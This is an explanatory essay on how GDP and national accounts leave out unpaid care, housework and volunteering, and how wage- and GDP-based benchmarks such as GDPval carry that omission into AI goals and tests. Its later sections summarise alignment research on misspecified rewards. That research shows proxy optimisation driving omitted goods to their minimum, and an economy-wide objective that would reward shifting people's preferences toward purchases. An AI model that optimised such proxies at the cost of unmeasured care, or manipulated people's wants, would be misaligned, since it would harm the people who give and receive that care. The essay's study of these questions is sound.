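# Why AI objectives built on measurable economic output misvalue unpaid human contributions

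## What economic statistics count and what they leave out

Unpaid contributions are care, housework, volunteering and art that benefit someone and that nobody is paid for. A daughter who bathes her father, a neighbour who coaches a children's football team and a fiddler who plays for free at a village dance each provide a nonmarket good, which is something people value that has no observed price because nobody sells it. Most economic statistics are based on prices and payments, and the best known of them, gross domestic product, leaves out most unpaid contributions.

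Economists have argued since at least the 1930s over what economic statistics should count. The question now matters for artificial intelligence too, because developers train, test and direct AI systems partly with records of wages, sales, employment and spending. When these records stand in for what people value, a system can misjudge whatever they leave out. It is hard to judge how often or how badly this happens without some idea of how national accounts work.

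### GDP and its boundaries

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the goods and services a country produces, usually over a quarter or a year. To avoid counting flour once at the mill and again in the bread, statisticians add up each producer's value added, which is the value of its output minus the value of what it bought and used up in production. Suppose a family pays $60 for a restaurant dinner that uses $20 of groceries. The farm and the shop add $20 to GDP, and the restaurant adds another $40 if it bought nothing else. If the family buys the same groceries and cooks the same dinner at home, GDP includes the $20 for the groceries but nothing for the cooking.

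Most countries follow the System of National Accounts (SNA), a manual that the United Nations prepares with the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund, the OECD and Eurostat. Its rules set the production boundary, which separates activity that statisticians count as production from activity they leave out. *Measuring well-being*, a United Nations draft chapter for the manual's 2025 edition, describes two such boundaries. The general production boundary includes any activity in which a household, firm or other institution uses labour, capital and materials to produce goods or services. The SNA production boundary is narrower and includes only what enters GDP. Home cooking falls inside the general boundary but outside the SNA boundary.

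The economist Margaret Reid proposed in 1934 that an unpaid activity is production if the household could pay someone else to do it. Under this third-person criterion, cooking falls inside the general boundary because a household can hire a cook, while eating falls outside it because no one can eat on another person's behalf. Payne's *Recommendations for the effective measurement of unpaid household services*, a guidance note for the 2025 edition, adopts a stricter 1977 wording by the economist Oli Hawrylyshyn, which requires that the hired person be able to do the job without changing its usefulness to the household.

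That extra condition matters a good deal for care. A sitter can read a bedtime story, but if the child wants her mother to read it, the sitter's reading is a different good. Care, unlike laundry, meets the condition only to the extent that the carer is replaceable, so even statisticians who want to count care end up counting only that part of it.

The two boundaries sort everyday activities in ways that few people would guess:

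| What a household does | Could it pay someone else? | In GDP? |
|---|---|---|
| Grows tomatoes and eats them | Yes | Yes, at an estimated value |
| Cooks the tomatoes for supper | Yes | No |
| Employs a cook | Yes | Yes |
| Lives in a house it owns | Yes, a landlord | Yes, at an estimated rent |
| Cleans that house | Yes | No |
| Carries water home from a well | Yes | Yes |
| Eats and sleeps | No | No |

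### Why a tomato counts and a stew does not

The United Nations draft of the manual's opening chapter counts all the goods that households make for themselves but leaves out the services, except for the work of paid domestic staff and the housing that owner-occupiers supply to themselves. It explains this split by when the household decides whether to sell or use what it produces. A gardener can pick ten kilos of tomatoes and then decide whether to sell or eat them, which makes the crop a close substitute for a market product. A parent who cooks supper has decided before starting that the family will eat it.

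The distinction between goods a household could sell and services it has already decided to consume only partly explains what GDP counts. Producing food for oneself counts and preparing meals does not, yet a household could sell a pot of stew as easily as a jar of tomato sauce. Owner-occupied housing fits the distinction even less well, since a family living in its own house has also decided in advance to consume the service. Accountants include an estimated rent for such housing largely because GDP would otherwise fall whenever tenants bought their homes, even though nobody's housing had changed.

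Housework poses the same problem, but here the accountants accept the drop in GDP. The English economist Arthur Cecil Pigou gave the classic example in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). If a man marries his housekeeper, national income, which Pigou called the national dividend, falls. If he paid her $30,000 a year, GDP included that amount as the output of paid domestic staff. When she does the same cooking and cleaning unpaid after the wedding, GDP is $30,000 lower. The opposite distortion occurs when paid work replaces unpaid work. Payne notes that the rise in women's employment can make growth look larger than it was, because some of the new market output replaced services that households used to produce for themselves.

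### The reasons for the boundary

The plainest reason economic statistics leave out unpaid household work is a shortage of data. Unpaid work for one's own family leaves no transactions to track, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). Statisticians must instead use time-use surveys, in which people record what they did through a day, usually in a diary. An entry might show forty minutes of cooking from half past five, with minding a toddler at the same time listed as a secondary activity. The United States has collected such data annually only since 2003, and many countries have never run a nationally representative survey. BEA reports that the lack of reliable data influenced the international decision to leave household production out. Each new survey weakens this argument for excluding it.

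Valuation is a harder problem, because hours of unpaid work must be converted into money. The United Nations drafters point out that if statisticians put a value on a home-cooked supper, they must also record an income for the cook and consumption by the family. The cook cannot save this income or pay the rent with it, and it has little to do with inflation or the other imbalances that policymakers watch. A central bank setting interest rates wants to know what people are buying and selling, and adding very large estimates for unpaid cooking and cleaning would make that harder to see.

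The drafters also warn about the effect on employment statistics, which treat anyone who works inside the SNA production boundary as economically active. If the boundary included cooking and cleaning for one's own household, everyone who does either would count as self-employed. Hardly anyone could then be unemployed, which would make unemployment figures useless to the governments that rely on them.

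These are fair reasons to keep one statistic narrow, but they don't bear on what the supper is worth. The drafters themselves describe the boundary as a deliberate compromise among the needs of different users.

### Objections from 1934 onwards

Simon Kuznets, who prepared early estimates of US national income, told Congress in 1934 that the welfare of a nation could "scarcely be inferred" from such a figure. The International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP, 2026) opens its discussion of household well-being with this warning. Kuznets was concerned about how people would use the figure and was not asking for housework to be included. He left it out of his own estimates, though *Households' invisible input to the economy* (Marszalek, 2025) reports that he acknowledged a significant part of household production was missing.

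Reid went further in the same year, arguing that a full picture of what households produce must include both paid and unpaid work, and that national accounts omit an important component of production when they leave out unpaid work. In her view, the figure fails as a measure of production, whether or not it is also used to measure welfare.

Early national accountants differed in what they counted more than the modern rule suggests. *What is an economy?*, a history of women's work in national accounting, describes how Phyllis Deane estimated incomes in British colonies in central Africa, where most people lived by subsistence farming. Her advisers wanted to exclude anything people did not exchange on a market. Deane refused to exclude so much because it would have left a large part of those economies unmeasured. Accountants elsewhere made other choices about what to include.

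The best-known criticism came from Marilyn Waring, a New Zealand political economist and former member of parliament, in *If Women Counted* (1988). Waring compared a girl in rural Zimbabwe, who gets up at four to carry water, with an American serviceman who waits underground for an order to fire a nuclear missile. The accountants of the time treated his duty as production and her day as idleness. Waring's objection was political as much as technical, because governments plan with these figures, and work missing from them tends to be missing from budgets too. According to E-International Relations, the next edition of the SNA, in 1993, brought water collection and some building repairs inside the production boundary but explicitly kept household services such as cooking and childcare outside it.

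Official bodies have since taken up much of this criticism. The National Academies in the United States argued that nonmarket output is not shown to be small or unimportant for policy just because it is hard to measure. A United Nations paper on unpaid household services warns that people may end up worse off if policy favours the paid economy over unpaid production at home.

### What the 2025 edition decided

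The current international standard for national accounts is the United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025*. The UN Economic and Social Council recommended that member states treat it as the standard for their accounts in a resolution of 10 June 2025, also titled *System of National Accounts 2025*. The resolution does not mention unpaid work. The manual keeps the basic theoretical framework of the 2008 edition but gives more room to well-being and sustainability.

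CISSTAT's *Production Boundary of the SNA* sets out the 2008 rules, under which domestic and personal services count only when paid staff provide them. A smaller exclusion is for "knowledge-capturing products" that households make for their own use, which accountants leave out by convention. These products include recorded music and film, so an album of songs that a mother records for her children adds nothing to GDP.

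The drafts for the 2025 System of National Accounts exclude unpaid household service work from GDP. The term means cooking, cleaning and care at home, and in the United Nations draft on well-being it also includes volunteer services for others. The drafters concede that this exclusion is a significant limitation when people use GDP to measure well-being, and they encourage countries to compile extended accounts. Earlier manuals called these satellite accounts. They are official accounts, kept alongside GDP, that measure areas GDP covers badly or not at all. A household satellite account might record how many hours a country's parents spend on childcare and what those hours are worth, without changing GDP.

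An account of household production has to reclassify some purchases as well as add a value for unpaid work. Once home cooking counts as production, the food a family buys becomes an input rather than final consumption, like the flour a baker uses, and the refrigerator becomes an investment, like a restaurant's. Extended GDP, which is GDP plus the estimated value added of household production, has to allow for these changes or it will count the groceries twice. The drafters also recommend recording the time spent on unpaid work, because a money value is unlikely to capture everything that work does for a household.

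Encouragement has limited force, however, because the draft lets each country choose which accounts to compile, according to its priorities and resources. Practice is also still developing. According to United Nations meeting notes, the OECD planned an expert group to compare countries' experience and collect experimental estimates. Meanwhile, another United Nations draft chapter, *National accounts and its contribution to measuring well-being and sustainability*, acknowledges that people widely use GDP to judge a country's general performance, including its living standards, although the statisticians who compile it routinely advise against this.

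### Proxies and three kinds of error

When people use GDP as a guide to making people better off, it becomes a proxy objective, a measurable target that a system optimises in place of what people want. Proxies are often useful, but they fail when meeting the target doesn't give people what they want. A parent who pays a teenager for each plate washed, for example, may end up with greasy plates. In Pigou's example, GDP falls when a man marries his housekeeper because her work is no longer paid, so a government that cared only about GDP would have reason to prevent the marriage.

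A value specification is any statement of what an AI system should pursue or respect. It can be a formula, a learned reward (a scoring rule that developers train from examples or human judgments) or a written document. "Help this family live well" is a value specification for a household assistant. "Maximise the hours its adults spend in paid work" is also a value specification, but it is a proxy objective that leaves out everything the adults do outside paid work.

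A specification can misvalue an unpaid contribution by omitting it, mispricing it or giving it the wrong sign. Suppose a system scores outcomes as *M* + *p* × *h*, where *M* is market output, *h* is hours of unpaid contribution and *p* is the weight the score gives each hour. Suppose an hour is really worth some positive amount *w*. Omission means *p* = 0. Mispricing means *p* is positive but differs from *w*. A wrong sign means *p* is negative, so the contribution counts against the person who makes it.

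Suppose a man leaves his job for three years to nurse his mother. His nursing counts for nothing in GDP, which is an omission. GDP may well fall when he leaves, but only because the output of his old job is lost. A satellite account might value his hours at the wage of a home aide. That figure is probably too low if his mother would otherwise have spent those years in hospital or simply prefers her son to a stranger, and too high if he is clumsy and she would rather have the aide. Either error is mispricing. When he looks for work again, an employer's screening software might lower his score for every month without a wage, which gives his care a negative value when it should have a positive one. Putting a price on care in the national accounts would repair the omission, though it might introduce some mispricing. It would not change the screening software, which penalises him for the gap in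 his pay record and has no entry for the care he gave.

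## Where economic data enter the goals and tests of AI

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, states its central goal partly in economic terms. Its 2018 Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's website still carried that wording in June 2026.

In OpenAI's Charter, economic value helps define what an AI must be able to do to count as AGI. The Charter separately states the company's goal, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, so it doesn't commit OpenAI to maximising output.

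The phrase is vague even as a threshold. "Economically valuable" could cover everything that meets Reid's third-person criterion, including cooking supper, or only work that earns a wage. "Most" is also unclear, because work could be measured in hours or in wages. To beat people at most hours of work, a system would probably have to cook, clean and mind children, since people spend so many hours on those things. But it could beat them at the work behind most of the national wage bill without doing anything people do unpaid.

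OpenAI has also described AGI without any economic test, using the phrase "generally smarter than humans" in *Our vision for the future of AGI* (2024). In *Our principles*, the company's chief executive, Altman (2026), leaves AGI undefined and hopes that people will be happier and more fulfilled, with an excellent life for everyone. In *OpenAI redefines its mission*, heise online stresses the same document's promise of "universal prosperity" and sees more emphasis on economic benefits than in the Charter. The document supports both readings, but Altman gives no measure of fulfilment, whereas figures for economic output are readily available.

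### The $100 billion clause

A contract needs a firmer definition than the Charter's. For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, a major investor, included a clause that would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the news site The Information reported the agreed test for AGI in December 2024. OpenAI would have to develop systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

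Profit is a much narrower test than economic value. A system that greatly helped people who couldn't pay for it would have brought OpenAI no closer to AGI under that clause.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. They amended the deal again in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would keep paying it a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and did not mention AGI. Willison infers from that phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that it is gone. The profit test in any case served to divide commercial rights, and nothing in this history suggests that engineers trained a model to meet it.

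### How GDPval chooses its tasks

Economic data have a more direct role in benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that developers use to compare models. In September 2025, OpenAI released one called GDPval, named after gross domestic product. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) explains how it was built.

GDPval draws its tasks from the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024, including manufacturing, finance, government and health care. Unpaid cooking and care add nothing to any sector's share of GDP, so this selection excludes them before any tasks are chosen. It also excludes volunteering, though less visibly. A hospice belongs to the health sector, but its volunteers' hours do not add to that sector's measured output. Unpaid music is left out too, along with much paid music, because arts and entertainment is not among the nine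 sectors.

Within each sector, the team selected the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages across all workers. An unpaid role has total wages of zero however many people fill it, so it would rank last even if its sector had qualified. To decide which occupations were digital, the team used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks each occupation into tasks. They prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label each task as digital or not, weighted the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency, and kept occupations whose work was at least 60% digital.

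OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) covers 44 occupations, which together earn about $3 trillion a year. There are five from every sector except retail, which has four. The list includes some paid care work, such as that of registered nurses, recreation workers, and child, family and school social workers. It does not include home health aides, childcare workers, cooks or cleaners.

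The team then recruited professionals to write the tasks. Each needed at least four years in the occupation and a résumé that showed recognition, promotion and management responsibility. The average recruit had 14 years of experience. A woman who has looked after her disabled son for 14 years has as much experience, but she has no promotions to list on a résumé.

Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. There are 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all, and OpenAI has published 220 of them.

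Patwardhan and colleagues also excluded tasks that involve manual work, communication between people or extensive tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people find hard to put into words. This leaves out a lot of paid work. GDPval can include a nurse's written care plan, but not her noticing that a patient who claims to be fine is frightened. It can include a social worker's report, but not the conversation that persuaded a child to talk.

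Finally, the team gave each task a dollar value by multiplying the hours it takes by the median hourly wage in its occupation. The average task takes 8.6 hours and is worth $391, but the median value is about $147 and the highest is $32,029. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that median wages probably understate what such experienced people cost. Statisticians use a similar calculation when they value housework at replacement cost, the wage of a person hired to do the same work. The method would therefore work for unpaid hours, but GDPval's earlier steps had already excluded them.

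A missing wage is not the only reason that unpaid contributions fall outside GDPval, as a few examples show:

| Contribution | Where it drops out | Would it get in if somebody paid for it? |
|---|---|---|
| A daughter bathes her father | Choice of sectors | No, it is physical work |
| She compares care homes in a spreadsheet | Choice of sectors | Probably, as a social worker's task |
| A volunteer plans a children's football season | Choice of sectors | Probably, as a recreation worker's task |
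| A volunteer keeps a lonely neighbour company | Choice of sectors | No, it depends on communication |
| A fiddler plays for free at a village dance | Choice of sectors | No, it is physical work in a sector below 5% |
| A paid nurse calms a frightened patient | Limits on tasks | No, somebody already pays for it |

The spreadsheet and the football season are the clearest cases of economic data distorting the test. Both involve computer work that produces something an expert could grade, but the test omits them because nobody pays for them. A language model can't bathe anyone, so a test of language models would omit the bath even if it were paid work.

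Prices affect GDPval's choice of tasks much more than its scores. Professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which, and the main result is the share of comparisons in which they judge the model's work to be better or equally good. A published task worth $13 counts as much as one worth $4,114. GDPval therefore omits unpaid work, but it does not misprice that work or count its value as negative.

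How serious the omission is depends on how people use the results. Patwardhan and colleagues wanted evidence of how AI might affect the economy before the effects show up in adoption rates and growth figures, and a sample of paid work suits that purpose well. But OpenAI also introduced GDPval to report progress on how models can help people in the real world, as part of its mission to benefit humanity. Paid computer work is a poor sample of the help people get, because so much of that help comes from family, friends and volunteers.

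A model that writes good nursing care plans on GDPval will probably also be good at helping a daughter plan her father's care, because skills carry over. But if it were bad at this, perhaps because its plans required a hospital's equipment and three shifts of staff, GDPval would not reveal the problem.

### Newer scores and narrower tests

Models have improved quickly on GDPval. In the first round of testing, graders judged 47.6% of the work by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to be at least as good as the human expert's. Three months later, *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reported a win rate of 70.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

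The newest results compare models only with one another, so they don't show how the leading models would do against a human professional. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gives models a web browser and a command line for the same tasks, then rates them on an Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the three are practically level.

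GDPval is also becoming less prominent. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists it among additional tests, outside the firm's main index. OpenAI published no GDPval score when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* instead gives results on tests such as AutomationBench, which covers business workflows. The model scored 41.4% on that test.

Some newer benchmarks are further from unpaid work than GDPval is. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, argue against building a benchmark around shares of GDP, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors. They chose domains such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and deliberately left out real estate, insurance and government, the sector in which GDPval included social workers and recreation workers. Expected revenue is a stricter filter than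 GDP, which includes public services that nobody buys. GDPx is also much harder than GDPval. When GDPx launched, the best model scored 12% on its tasks, which number 206 according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026).

The data company Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* also test "economically valuable tasks" in professional services, medicine and software. One of them, APEX-Agents, consists of work from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the highest score on it, 75.5%.

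SWE-Lancer, an earlier OpenAI benchmark, is the most directly linked to pay. It uses freelance software projects and the sums that clients paid for them, and the question in its subtitle is whether language models can earn $1 million. A bug that a client paid $1,000 to fix counts ten times as much as one that cost $100. The same repair by a volunteer on a free program has no payout, even if millions of people use the program.

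### Sorting AI use by occupation

Companies also publish statistics on how people use their models, and these categories, too, come largely from paid work. Anthropic's Economic Index matches conversations with its Claude models to the tasks in O*NET. This makes AI use easy to compare with employment and wages, but it hides who is doing the work. If a father asks how to settle a baby who won't sleep, the closest match is a childcare worker's task. His question then adds to the evidence on AI in a paid occupation, although nobody pays him for the care.

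OpenAI divides its public data on ChatGPT into work and non-work use. This keeps the father's question out of the job statistics but groups it with requests for a film to watch. Reid's criterion would separate the two, because the father could hire someone to settle the baby, but nobody can hire someone to enjoy a film for them. OpenAI's data on business customers are more detailed, and it reports, for example, that almost half of the messages from software and data science teams concern coding.

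### From benchmark to training

This doesn't mean that developers train chat models to raise GDP. A benchmark measures a finished model, and its aim can be quite different from that of the training that produced the model. Developers first train a chat model to predict text. They then adjust it using human judgements of its answers, written principles such as OpenAI's Model Spec, and practice on tasks with results they can score. A person who prefers a kind and accurate answer to a question about a dying parent rewards that answer regardless of what care workers earn.

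A benchmark can still influence training when developers use it to choose what a model practises. OpenAI reports that it gave an experimental, internal version of GPT-5 extra training to see whether its GDPval performance would improve, and it did. This is direct evidence that GDPval can guide training, but not that OpenAI used it this way for a model it sold. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that it combined better computer skills with training specific to professional environments. This is evidence that paid work shaped the training of a released model, though OpenAI does not say whether wages or GDP shares guided its choice of environments.

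OpenAI also trained an automated grader to predict which of two pieces of work a professional would prefer. The grader agrees with human experts 66% of the time, not far below the 71% agreement between the experts themselves. OpenAI offers it only as an experimental research service for scoring, but a developer could in principle use a similar grader to train a model. The training would then reward work that professionals in those 44 occupations prefer.

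The evidence that economic benchmarks affect release decisions is weaker. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an earlier version of its GDPval test, which by the usual Elo formula means Astra would win about 44% of direct comparisons. OpenAI released Astra anyway. This is only one hint that GDPval does not decide releases, because OpenAI may have had better results from its own tests. OpenAI does document a direct link between testing and release for cybersecurity. It found that Astra met the "Critical" threshold in its safety rules, and it launched the model with added safeguards and had it refuse to write working exploits.

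Benchmarks may also guide investment by helping companies predict where customers will use a better model. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) links GDPval to the behaviour of business users. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), OpenAI's researchers compared 19 types of department, such as engineering and sales. In departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval, the share of requests going to the most advanced models tended to grow faster. The correlation was 0.34, so benchmark gains account for about 12% of the variation between departments. With only 19 departments, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The researchers conclude that benchmarks may help forecast usage but miss some of what drives it.

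A company that trusted such forecasts would have a reason to spend more on the kinds of work that GDPval covers. OpenAI may do so, but this is an inference because the study records past usage rather than spending decisions. The study also leaves out households because it covers only ChatGPT's two business plans.

Revenue gives developers a reason to favour paid work even without a benchmark, because businesses buy AI to do work they would otherwise pay for. Individuals buy subscriptions too, so developers also have a reason to support some unpaid work. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra's ability to fill in online forms, organise calendars and take on "time-consuming life tasks", which would include much household administration. A daughter who pays for ChatGPT to handle her father's paperwork gives OpenAI a commercial reason to do it well, although the hours she spends caring for him have no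 price.

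## What optimisation does to the things an objective omits

Optimising an objective can leave the things it omits unharmed. A thermostat's target omits the garden, for example, but heating the house doesn't harm the garden. An AI system whose objective omits the hours a daughter spends with her father might likewise have no effect on those hours, or it might gradually displace them. Much depends on whether what the objective counts competes with what it omits, and on how far the system optimises. Economists studying employees had worked out a good deal of this before it became a question about AI.

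### Two tasks and one measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers bonuses for test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill pupils in the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the test did not measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom built a model in which either side can be right.

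An employer has a worker with two tasks. The employer sees a noisy measure of the first task and nothing at all of the second, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of *b* for each unit of measured performance. The best bonus is

*b* = (*B*₁ − *d* × *B*₂) / (1 + *k*)

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer, and *d* is how much unmeasured effort the worker drops for each extra unit of measured effort. In the original notation *d* is *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂, where *C*₁₂ is how much harder extra work on one task makes the other, and *C*₂₂ is how fast the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. The last term, *k*, reflects the cost of exposing a worker to luck in the measurement, and is zero for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

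Suppose an agency that sends aides to old people's homes can count baths and meals but not company. An extra hour of baths and meals is worth $30, an hour of company is worth $20, and each extra hour of countable work displaces half an hour of company. If the aides don't mind risk, the best bonus for countable work is $20 an hour rather than $30, because each extra hour loses $10 worth of company. If company is worth $60 an hour, the best bonus is zero. If it is worth more than that, the best bonus is negative, which means the agency should deduct pay for each extra bath.

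The sign of *d* matters as much as its size. Aides may chat while they bathe people, in which case paying for bathing, the measured task, also increases company, the unmeasured one. If each extra hour of bathing brings a quarter of an hour more company, *d* is −0.25, and with company worth $20 the best bonus rises to $35.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that the best contract is sometimes a fixed wage with no bonus, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. This holds when the job is worthless without some of the unmeasured task and the worker can move attention freely between that task and the measured one. Any bonus, however small, would then draw all the worker's attention to the measured task. The result assumes that people will do a certain amount of work willingly and don't much mind how they divide it. That is plausible for teachers and nurses, but a system trained only on a score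 has no such willingness.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply the economics of incomplete contracts to AI. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, meaning they don't cover everything that might happen, because drafters can't foresee every case, careful drafting costs money, and courts can't verify some of the things that matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find close parallels in the design of AI rewards and conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. Markets are incomplete too, and the paper's examples of things people value but cannot fully trade include caring for one's own children.

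A lesson from the multitask model is that designers should sometimes reward a measurable outcome less than they could. For example, it is easy to reward a self-driving car for speed but hard to reward it for letting other drivers merge, so a strong reward for speed may produce a car that never lets anyone in.

Human contracts are safeguarded by implied terms, which reward functions lack. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays her only for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in her way, she walks around it, because she would expect to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed if she broke it. Avoiding the vase is an implied term of her contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over.

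Care relies heavily on implied terms. A babysitter's agreement, for example, doesn't mention what to do about a nightmare. The contrast between people and machines is less stark than in 2018, because language models trained on human writing can list many of these terms when asked. But whether a model's behaviour follows them depends on what training rewarded.

### A proxy and a shared limit

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) takes up the same problem without a worker or a wage. It models a world with *L* attributes that people care about. True value rises with every attribute, but a shared resource limit prevents all of them from rising together, and each has a minimum level. The proxy objective covers only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*. A system then changes the world step by step, within the resource limit, until the proxy is as high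 as possible.

Their Theorem 1 shows that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the process would not have settled, because the system could lower that attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommendation system. Its four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Optimising a proxy that includes any two of these attributes eventually lowers total value.

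Suppose the same limit applies to just two attributes, market output *m* and care *c*, so that *m*² + *c*² ≤ 100 and neither can fall below zero. True value is *m* + *c*, but the proxy is *m* alone.

| Market output *m* | Care *c* | Resources used, of 100 | True value *m* + *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 72 | 12 |
| 8 | 6 | 100 | 14 |
| 9 | 4.36 | 100 | 13.36 |
| 9.74 | 2.26 | 100 | 12 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

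At first there are spare resources, so output rises to 8 without any loss of care and everyone is better off. After that, each unit of output gained removes more care than the last. Raising output from 9.74 to 10 adds about a quarter of a unit and removes all the remaining care, more than two units. The highest possible value is 14.14, with output and care both at 7.07. The optimiser comes close to that value but doesn't stop there, because the proxy is still rising.

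The final state is worse than the starting state only because care is worth so much here. If a unit of care were worth half a unit of output, the starting state would be worth 9 and the final state 10, so giving up care entirely would be an improvement, though still short of the best possible 11.18. The two states are equally good when a unit of care is worth two-thirds of a unit of output. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make the same point about Theorem 1 in general, noting that its outcome "may not even be suboptimal".

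### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 gives two conditions that together guarantee a bad outcome. The first is that, for any level of value, the set of feasible states worth at least that much is compact, which here means that no attribute can rise or fall without limit while the state stays feasible and at least that valuable. This rules out a world in which ever more market output could compensate for ever less care. The second is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum.

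If compactness holds, then for any level of value, however low, there is a floor low enough that fully optimising any incomplete proxy, by any method, brings value down to that level or below. Conversely, if compactness fails, there is some incomplete proxy and some path along which value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

In the example, the floor is zero, so the damage stops at 10. (A lower floor would need a different resource limit, because squaring would make severe neglect use up resources instead of freeing them.) The theorem is therefore most worrying for care whose absence does real harm, such as feeding a frail man who would die without it. It is less worrying for contributions like playing the fiddle at a village dance, which would only be duller without the music.

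An economist might object to the compactness condition, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis assumes that enough money can compensate for most losses, at least within the range that policies usually cover. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that their condition holds if, among other things, each extra unit of an attribute adds less value, relative to the resources it uses, than the one before. That seems right for most people's income, but it is harder to say whether it holds for a whole economy that keeps inventing new things to buy.

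Omitting a good, mispricing it and giving it the wrong sign also have different effects under optimisation. If the objective in the example is *m* + 0.5*c*, care gets half its true weight. The optimum is then about 8.94 units of output and 4.47 of care, with a true value of 13.42. That is 5% below the best possible value, whereas omitting care leads to a value 29% below it. A wrong sign leads to the same final state as omission, but care starts to fall immediately, even while there are spare resources, because cutting it directly raises the score.

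A rough weight on care works so well here because the limit on combinations of output and care is curved. If each extra unit of output always reduced care by the same amount, the optimum would be at one extreme or the other, and a slightly wrong weight could do as much damage as no weight.

### An economy that maximises purchases

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model the proxy abstractly. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, proposes a specific proxy for an economy in which AI does all production and management and people only consume. The objective is to maximise consumption weighted by market price. McAllester compares purchases to votes on what the economy should make, and considers an economy that responds to them aligned, in a sense, with human values.

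The model consists of commodities and production processes. Each process uses up some commodities and makes others. Whatever remains after production goes to consumers, at the prices that make them buy exactly that amount. A commodity that production uses up completely never reaches consumers, so it has no consumer price, and McAllester sets its price to zero. For example, if a car company uses every engine it makes, engines have a price of zero in the objective.

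Engines still get a value in the model, through a result that McAllester takes from the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich. A production plan satisfies the model's test for an optimum exactly when one can assign shadow prices to the goods that consumers don't buy directly, at which every process in use breaks even and no idle process would make a profit. If a car sells for $20,000 and needs one engine and $12,000 of other inputs, the engine's shadow price is $8,000, a value it gets from the car.

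McAllester doesn't discuss unpaid care, so what follows is an inference from the model. A daughter's care for her father is not for sale, so it has no consumer price. It could have a shadow price only as an input to something consumers buy. Some care would qualify in today's economy, because parents raise the people who make the cars. But McAllester's economy uses no human labour, so raising a child contributes nothing to production, and care that nobody sells would have neither kind of price.

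The daughter's unpaid care for her father wouldn't necessarily disappear. If nobody has a job, she has all day to spend with him, and her time isn't needed for production. The pressure would come through her purchases. If she rents a companion robot to sit with him, the objective rises by the price of the rental, but if she sits with him herself, it doesn't rise at all. Anything that persuaded her to rent the robot would therefore count as progress, even if her father preferred her company. Her freedom to refuse protects her, because a robot nobody wants has no price, but it protects her less against a system that is good at changing what she wants.

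McAllester also acknowledges that purchases give rich people more influence than poor people and that the model does not address fairness, but suggests that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income. The paper leaves open whether automated pursuit of the objective would have "alignment vulnerabilities" as the economy changes.

### When a means becomes the goal

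Another weakness of market output as an objective is that people mostly want it as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even slightly confusing means with ends can be disastrous. Its example has three abstract states but is easier to follow as a story.

A woman's father lives abroad. An ordinary day is worth 0 to her, a day of overtime is worth −1, and a day with her father is worth 100. She can visit him only after a day of overtime pays for the ticket, and on each ordinary day overtime has a 1% chance of being available. After each visit she returns to ordinary life. If she always takes the overtime and then the trip, her days are worth 0.97 on average.

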